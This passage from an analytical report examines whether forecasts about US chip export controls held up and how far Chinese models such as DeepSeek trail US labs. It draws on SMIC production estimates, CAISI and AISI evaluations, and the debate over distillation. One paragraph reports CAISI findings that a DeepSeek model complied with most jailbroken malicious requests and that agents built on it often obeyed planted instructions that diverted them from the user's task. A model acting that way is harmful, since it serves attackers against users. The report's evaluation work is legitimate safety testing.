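Heim and Huang were therefore half right, because upgrading has been difficult. Shan and Patel (2026) wrote in SemiAnalysis's *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs". The newest models that DePue could read from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all matched Hopper chips, although some of those could be H200s. But the controls did not keep DeepSeek, or three other Chinese laboratories with Blackwell matches, away from the latest hardware. Overseas sites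 also supplied it in bulk. Unemployment Labs cites a Wall Street Journal report of about 36,000 Blackwells going into Malaysian data centres for ByteDance. Heim and Huang had warned that their forecast assumed controls without leaks. They had also made their strongest claim conditional on new models needing 100,000 chips to train, and V4 used a small fraction of that.

### How many chips could SMIC make?

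Allen's most specific forecast was about SMIC, the foundry that makes Huawei's Ascend chips. In early 2025 it was producing about 20,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres. Sources told CSIS that SMIC had acquired idle US-built equipment from other Chinese factories and expected to reach 50,000 a month by the end of the year.

CSIS's figures for each stage give a ceiling for Huawei's output. A wafer holds about 80 Ascend 910B dies (the pieces of silicon that carry the circuits), of which 20%, or 16, work fully. Each Ascend 910C combines two dies, and about 75% of the finished units survive packaging. In a year that comes to

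50,000 × 80 × 0.20 ÷ 2 × 0.75 × 12 = 3.6 million chips.

This estimate assumes that there is enough high-bandwidth memory and that SMIC makes nothing else at 7 nanometres. Allen thought the second assumption unlikely to hold, because Huawei needs the same production lines for phones and network equipment. The estimate also depends heavily on yield. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that SMIC's yield had reached 40%, which would double the ceiling, but industry sources told CSIS that this was wrong. A 910C does about 60% of the work of an H100 when answering users' queries, so 3.6 million of them would equal some 2.2 million H100s.

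SMIC does not publish its 7-nanometre output separately, so its accounts can't show whether it met the target. Huawei's statements give only a rough idea. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, said in September 2026 that Ascend chips now outsold Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). But that is the seller's own claim about market share, and Nvidia's share had been shrinking for political reasons. The same month, Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026) reported the company's "candid admission that supply cannot keep up". The shortage doesn't prove that SMIC missed its target of 50,000 wafers, since demand may have grown faster than supply. Allen also predicted in March 2025 that China would have millions of Ascend chips "within the next year or two", and that period has a few months left.

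### Has domestic supply eased the pressure?

Triolo acknowledged that the controls would make it harder for Chinese companies to get large amounts of computing power, but expected the pressure to "ease over time as domestic sources ramp up". He gave no date, so the forecast is hard to prove wrong. It has come true to different degrees for running models and for training them.

Chinese chips are now a working alternative for inference, which means running finished models. On September 30, 2026, DeepSeek published versions of several core software libraries for Huawei's Ascend chips. That was a considerable change from early 2025, when, according to industry sources who spoke to CSIS, the company judged Huawei's software very harshly and thought it was years from being viable. Allen warned at the time that DeepSeek's unusual skill in low-level programming would make the company a much greater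 threat to Nvidia if it ever devoted itself to Huawei's chips. Deng (2026) reported in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* that Huawei and its smaller rival Cambricon were set to dominate the domestic market for AI servers.

Training on Chinese chips is further behind. The most advanced public example with a DeepSeek model covers only post-training, which usually takes far less computing than pre-training. In June 2026 the Shenzhen government said that a Huawei-led team had used 1,000 Ascend 910Cs to post-train a DeepSeek model of 1.6 trillion parameters (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with pre-training, according to Feng (2026) in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*. Meituan, best known for food delivery, may be an exception.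 It says it trained its LongCat-2.0 model entirely on "AI ASIC superpods", and DePue found no trace of Nvidia hardware in the model.

TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) repeats a Chinese newspaper report, based on industry sources, that DeepSeek will train its next flagship model on Ascend hardware. Li's *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (2026) adds that the training is reportedly planned for 2027 on the Ascend 950. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2027 or 2028. If DeepSeek trains a competitive V5 on Huawei chips, Triolo's forecast will look right. But Huawei can't yet meet demand, and Liang still names computing power as the main obstacle, so the pressure from export controls has eased only in part.

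### What the four analysts said later

Allen testified to a Senate subcommittee on December 2, 2025, six days before Trump announced the H200 decision. In *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025), he said the government had implemented the controls badly but that they had still "contributed significantly" to the US lead. He thought that without them, China might well have been the first to build a cluster of a million AI chips. He had taken the same position in March 2025 and had criticized the implementation since 2023.

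He told the senators that the controls had at different times both helped and hindered Chinese companies, and agreed that they had strengthened China's desire to make its own equipment. But he argued that this desire didn't mean China would be able to make it, and that China had come to dominate solar cells and electric cars without US controls to provoke it.

In a mid-2025 essay, Triolo repeated his pre-R1 objection that Chinese companies would find a way around the restrictions. He had also become more optimistic about China's near-term prospects. In 2024, he and Kendra Schaefer had expected training to become harder once stockpiles ran down, in twelve to eighteen months. A year later, he wrote that China had enough computing power for at least the next two generations of models, without mentioning the earlier estimate.

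Heim's articles of January and February 2025 applied the framework he had published in 2023 and recommended tighter rules, so they were consistent with his earlier views. They predate the H200 decision and V4, and shouldn't be taken as his verdict on either. Schneider's comments after R1 shouldn't be taken as his verdict on them either. ChinaTalk was still covering the issue in June 2026, when the blurb for Schneider (2026), *Emergency Pod*, included the complaint that chips were "free to be sent to China because of loopholes the administration created". The complaint is unattributed and can't be counted as Schneider's own, because he had a guest, Chris McGuire.

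## Did DeepSeek narrow the gap with the leading US laboratories?

*The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (Toner, Xiao and Ding, 2023), published in Foreign Affairs, argued that regulating AI in the United States was unlikely to let China overtake it. Some American technology executives were warning that spring that it could. The article put Chinese language models "years, not months" behind and cited Chinese researchers who said the lag was at least two or three years. It also argued that much of the excitement about Chinese AI was hype. WuDao 2.0, a Chinese model with ten times as many parameters as OpenAI's GPT-3, was several models combined, and Baidu launched its answer to ChatGPT with prerecorded demonstrations. Chinese laboratories also relied heavily on foreign research, and the article compared them to a slower cyclist in the leaders' slipstream, who would probably lose speed if the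 leaders did.

Jeffrey Ding, one of the three, gave a shorter lag for a particular model. In Asterisk's *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, he said Chinese laboratories had matched GPT-3 about one and a half to two years after its release. Later data suggests that the gap was already closing. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI builds by combining many benchmarks into one scale, the widest Chinese lag since 2023 was 14 months. "Years" was therefore probably too strong, though test scores can't show whether China depended on foreign research.

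In November 2024 Ding argued in China Leadership Monitor that people who judged China by its innovations were overrating its challenge to the US, because China was weaker at spreading AI through its economy. The article appeared a month before V3, so it wasn't a response to DeepSeek.

### Estimates in the months after R1

After R1, published estimates of the lag ranged from three to ten months. In his March 2025 CSIS report, Allen judged V3 and R1 broadly comparable to the best US models of mid-2024, naming Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Sonnet came out in June 2024 and the first version of o1 in September, which implies a lag of about four to six months. Allen also thought it unrealistic to expect a US lead of more than a year or two, as Lim (2025) quoted in the Fortune article *Chinese advances like DeepSeek have 'narrowed' AI gap with U.S.* This was the most he thought the US could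 hope to keep, so it is compatible with a current lag of six months.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, also put R1 roughly level with o1. In Sheehan and Winter-Levy (2025), *Chips, China, and a Lot of Money*, he added that Chinese companies had never caught up so fast. But according to early reports, OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, was far ahead of o1, and he wanted to see whether DeepSeek could match o3 too. In May, the security company Recorded Future (2025) used public rankings to estimate a lag of three to six months.

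Amodei gave the longest estimate of the gap, calling V3 "close to the performance of US models 7-10 months older" in a passage of his essay that the technology site BGR reproduced. Heim and Huang gave no number, but warned that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best capabilities private while Chinese companies release more of theirs, so comparing public models makes China look closer than it is. This is plausible, but outsiders can't measure how much each company holds back.

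### How to count a lag

Some of this disagreement is only about which dates to compare. Amodei used training dates. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months before he wrote, and DeepSeek trained V3 in November and December. The two models' releases were about six months apart. The gap between o1 and R1 also depends on the dates compared. DeepSeek published benchmark results for a preview of R1 in November 2024, about two months after the first version of o1 came out, but released the finished model two months later.

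The measured gap depends at least as much on the choice of test. Questions from a public test can leak into a model's training data, and developers can tune a model for the tests they expect customers to judge it by. Held-out tests keep their questions private, which makes them harder to prepare for. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by roughly four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones.

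Many published estimates of the lag cover open-weight models from any country, not Chinese models specifically. This made a big difference in 2024. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that Llama 3.1 405B, an American model, was only 71 days behind the best closed models when it came out. Open-weight estimates also exclude some Chinese models, such as those behind ByteDance's Doubao chatbot, because they are closed.

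Finally, many indexes give a gap in points, which someone has to convert into time. Suppose the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by 14 points a year and a Chinese model is 7 points behind. The lag is then

7 ÷ 14 = 0.5 years, or six months.

Converting points to months with the formula works only if progress is steady. Epoch AI at one point reported that open-weight models trailed by an average of about 7 points and three months, half the lag the formula gives. It compared the 7 points to the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, which came out less than four months apart. When the leader jumps like that, a follower can be many points behind the new model while still matching one from a few months earlier. The two measures can therefore move in different directions, and the gap in ability can grow while the lag in months stays the same.

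### What government testers found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, has tested DeepSeek's models twice. In September 2025, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared R1, an updated R1 and the newer V3.1 with four US models on 19 benchmarks. The best US model beat V3.1 on almost all of them, and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity. CAISI did not estimate how many months DeepSeek was behind.

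It found a larger difference in security, which a lag expressed in months does not measure. With a common jailbreaking technique, the updated R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as those built on leading US models to obey malicious instructions planted to divert them from a user's task.

The second evaluation, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, came out in May 2026 and put DeepSeek about eight months behind. CAISI borrowed a method from school testing that estimates students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions together. Each model *i* has an ability θ*ᵢ* and each task *j* a difficulty δ*ⱼ*, and the chance of success is

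*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*)).

CAISI then rescaled the models' ability scores so that each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

DeepSeek's own results made V4 Pro look about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. The results differ mainly because of the choice of tests. On GPQA, a public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, a private test in which models translate software from one programming language to another, V4 Pro scored 44%, Opus 4.6 60% and GPT-5.5 78%.

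CAISI may be biased. Its first evaluation came with a statement from the commerce secretary that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". But for V4 Pro it chose its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA score to check that it was running the model properly. It also reported, in DeepSeek's favour, that V4 Pro was cheaper to use than the most cost-competitive US model of similar ability on five of seven benchmarks. In 2025 it had found a US model 35% cheaper than V3.1. The eight-month figure is therefore credible for this mix of tasks, but it is so high partly because of the private tests and partly because CAISI gave a fifth of the weight to cybersecurity, where V4 Pro did badly.

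### Other measurements from 2026

Most other estimates of the gap are shorter. According to NDTV, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, compared Chinese open-weight models with older closed ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used data from METR, a research group that measures the length of the tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete in half its attempts. Alvin Graylin, a technology executive who has helped US companies in China for 35 years, estimated the gap for the whole frontier in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an essay for the Asia Society.

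| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | DeepSeek V4 Pro, partly on private tests | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | All Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| UK AI Security Institute, via NDTV | Leading Chinese open-weight models, including V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | Open-weight models, by length of task | About 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
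| Graylin | Best Chinese models | 2 to 3 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, on the day its weights came out | 64 days |

Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data and estimated that open models lagged closed ones by 4.4 months. The length of task that closed models could handle was doubling every 5.5 months, so this lag implies that they could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models could (2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5)). Mozilla campaigns for open-source software, but its estimate is almost the same as Epoch's.

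Graylin put the gap at two to three months, down from 12 to 14, but gave no method for either estimate. His lower figure is close to what DeepSeek's own benchmarks implied for V4 and to Raschka's figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Comparing public results on the day of release is the most favourable way to count. Raschka measured the lag from the first public closed model to reach the same score on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis. By December 3, 2026, Kimi's lag had grown from 64 days to 93, only because 29 more days had passed.

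DeepSeek narrowed the gap with the leading US laboratories, but the gap then widened again, and Moonshot did at least as much as DeepSeek to narrow it in 2026. R1 was 130 days behind on Raschka's measure, which equals the time between OpenAI's release of the first version of o1 on September 12, 2024 and R1's release on January 20, 2025. The analysis of 17 benchmarks found that the gap between open and closed models was smallest around R1's release. For most of 2025, the UK institute put that gap at six to ten months. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when it came out, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind.

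Even then, the overall lag of "95 days" hid large differences between subjects, and the gap in cyber capabilities was much bigger than that figure suggests. In July 2026 the British and American institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. According to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026), K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top US models, which the study did not name, averaged 76.2%.

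Allen told senators in December 2025 that computing power was the largest single US advantage, but did not estimate the gap between models. The claim is about the inputs to AI and could be true whether Chinese models were two months behind or ten. A contributor to the Council on Foreign Relations' discussion of V4 went further, arguing that closing the loopholes in the controls could produce a lead of years. That would restore the gap that Toner, Xiao and Ding described in 2023, but all measurements from 2026 show a much smaller one.

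### Did DeepSeek copy from OpenAI?

The lag is surprisingly short given how little computing power Chinese companies have. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese laboratories MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). One possible explanation is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs.

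OpenAI told the New York Times on January 29, 2025 that it was reviewing "indications that DeepSeek may have inappropriately distilled our models", which would have broken OpenAI's terms of service. In his report for CSIS, Allen called the evidence "quite strong", because early versions of DeepSeek's models often answered "I'm ChatGPT" when users asked what they were. The evidence is weaker than he suggests, since the web was full of ChatGPT's writing by 2024 and a model could pick up the phrase there without DeepSeek ever querying OpenAI's systems. The answer shows that ChatGPT's output got into the training data, but not how it got there or how much it helped.

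Allen accepted that distillation is an ordinary technique, which OpenAI itself used to make GPT-4o-mini from GPT-4o. He was more worried about the economics than about who had broken the rules. A typical new drug costs about $2.4 billion to develop and very little to copy, and companies pay for the research because patents keep copies off the market for years. If AI models are as cheap to copy and have no such protection, the company that pays for a breakthrough may not be able to profit from it. Allen doubted lawsuits would help, since Chinese courts had sided with local companies in similar disputes over chips.

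By 2026 some people were attributing most of China's progress to theft or distillation. Graylin replied that most or all laboratories, including American ones, distil one another's models. He thought Chinese companies got caught more often because they have to query closed US models through their owners' systems, whereas anyone can download a Chinese open-weight model and use it unobserved. His example was Cursor, a US coding company that presented a fine-tuned version of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 as its own model. The example shows that Americans build on Chinese work too, but fine-tuning a model that its developer has released is different from extracting answers from one whose owner forbids it. Graylin offered no evidence that US laboratories extract answers from each other's models in this way, beyond calling it common knowledge. His better argument was that about half of the world's AI researchers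 come from China, which makes it hard to believe that copying explains most of what they produce.

Distillation can help a company stay close behind the leader but not overtake it, because someone else has to build the stronger model first. A company also can't distill models that US companies keep private, so it would lag further behind those than behind public ones. Every model at the top of Epoch's index since 2023 has been American, which is consistent with this account. A shortage of chips would produce the same pattern, though, and both explanations could be true. Distillation explains video generation less well. Graylin wrote that Kling 3.0 and Seedance 2.0, from the Chinese companies Kuaishou and ByteDance, significantly outperformed OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo. If so, their developers must have done more than copy Sora and Veo.
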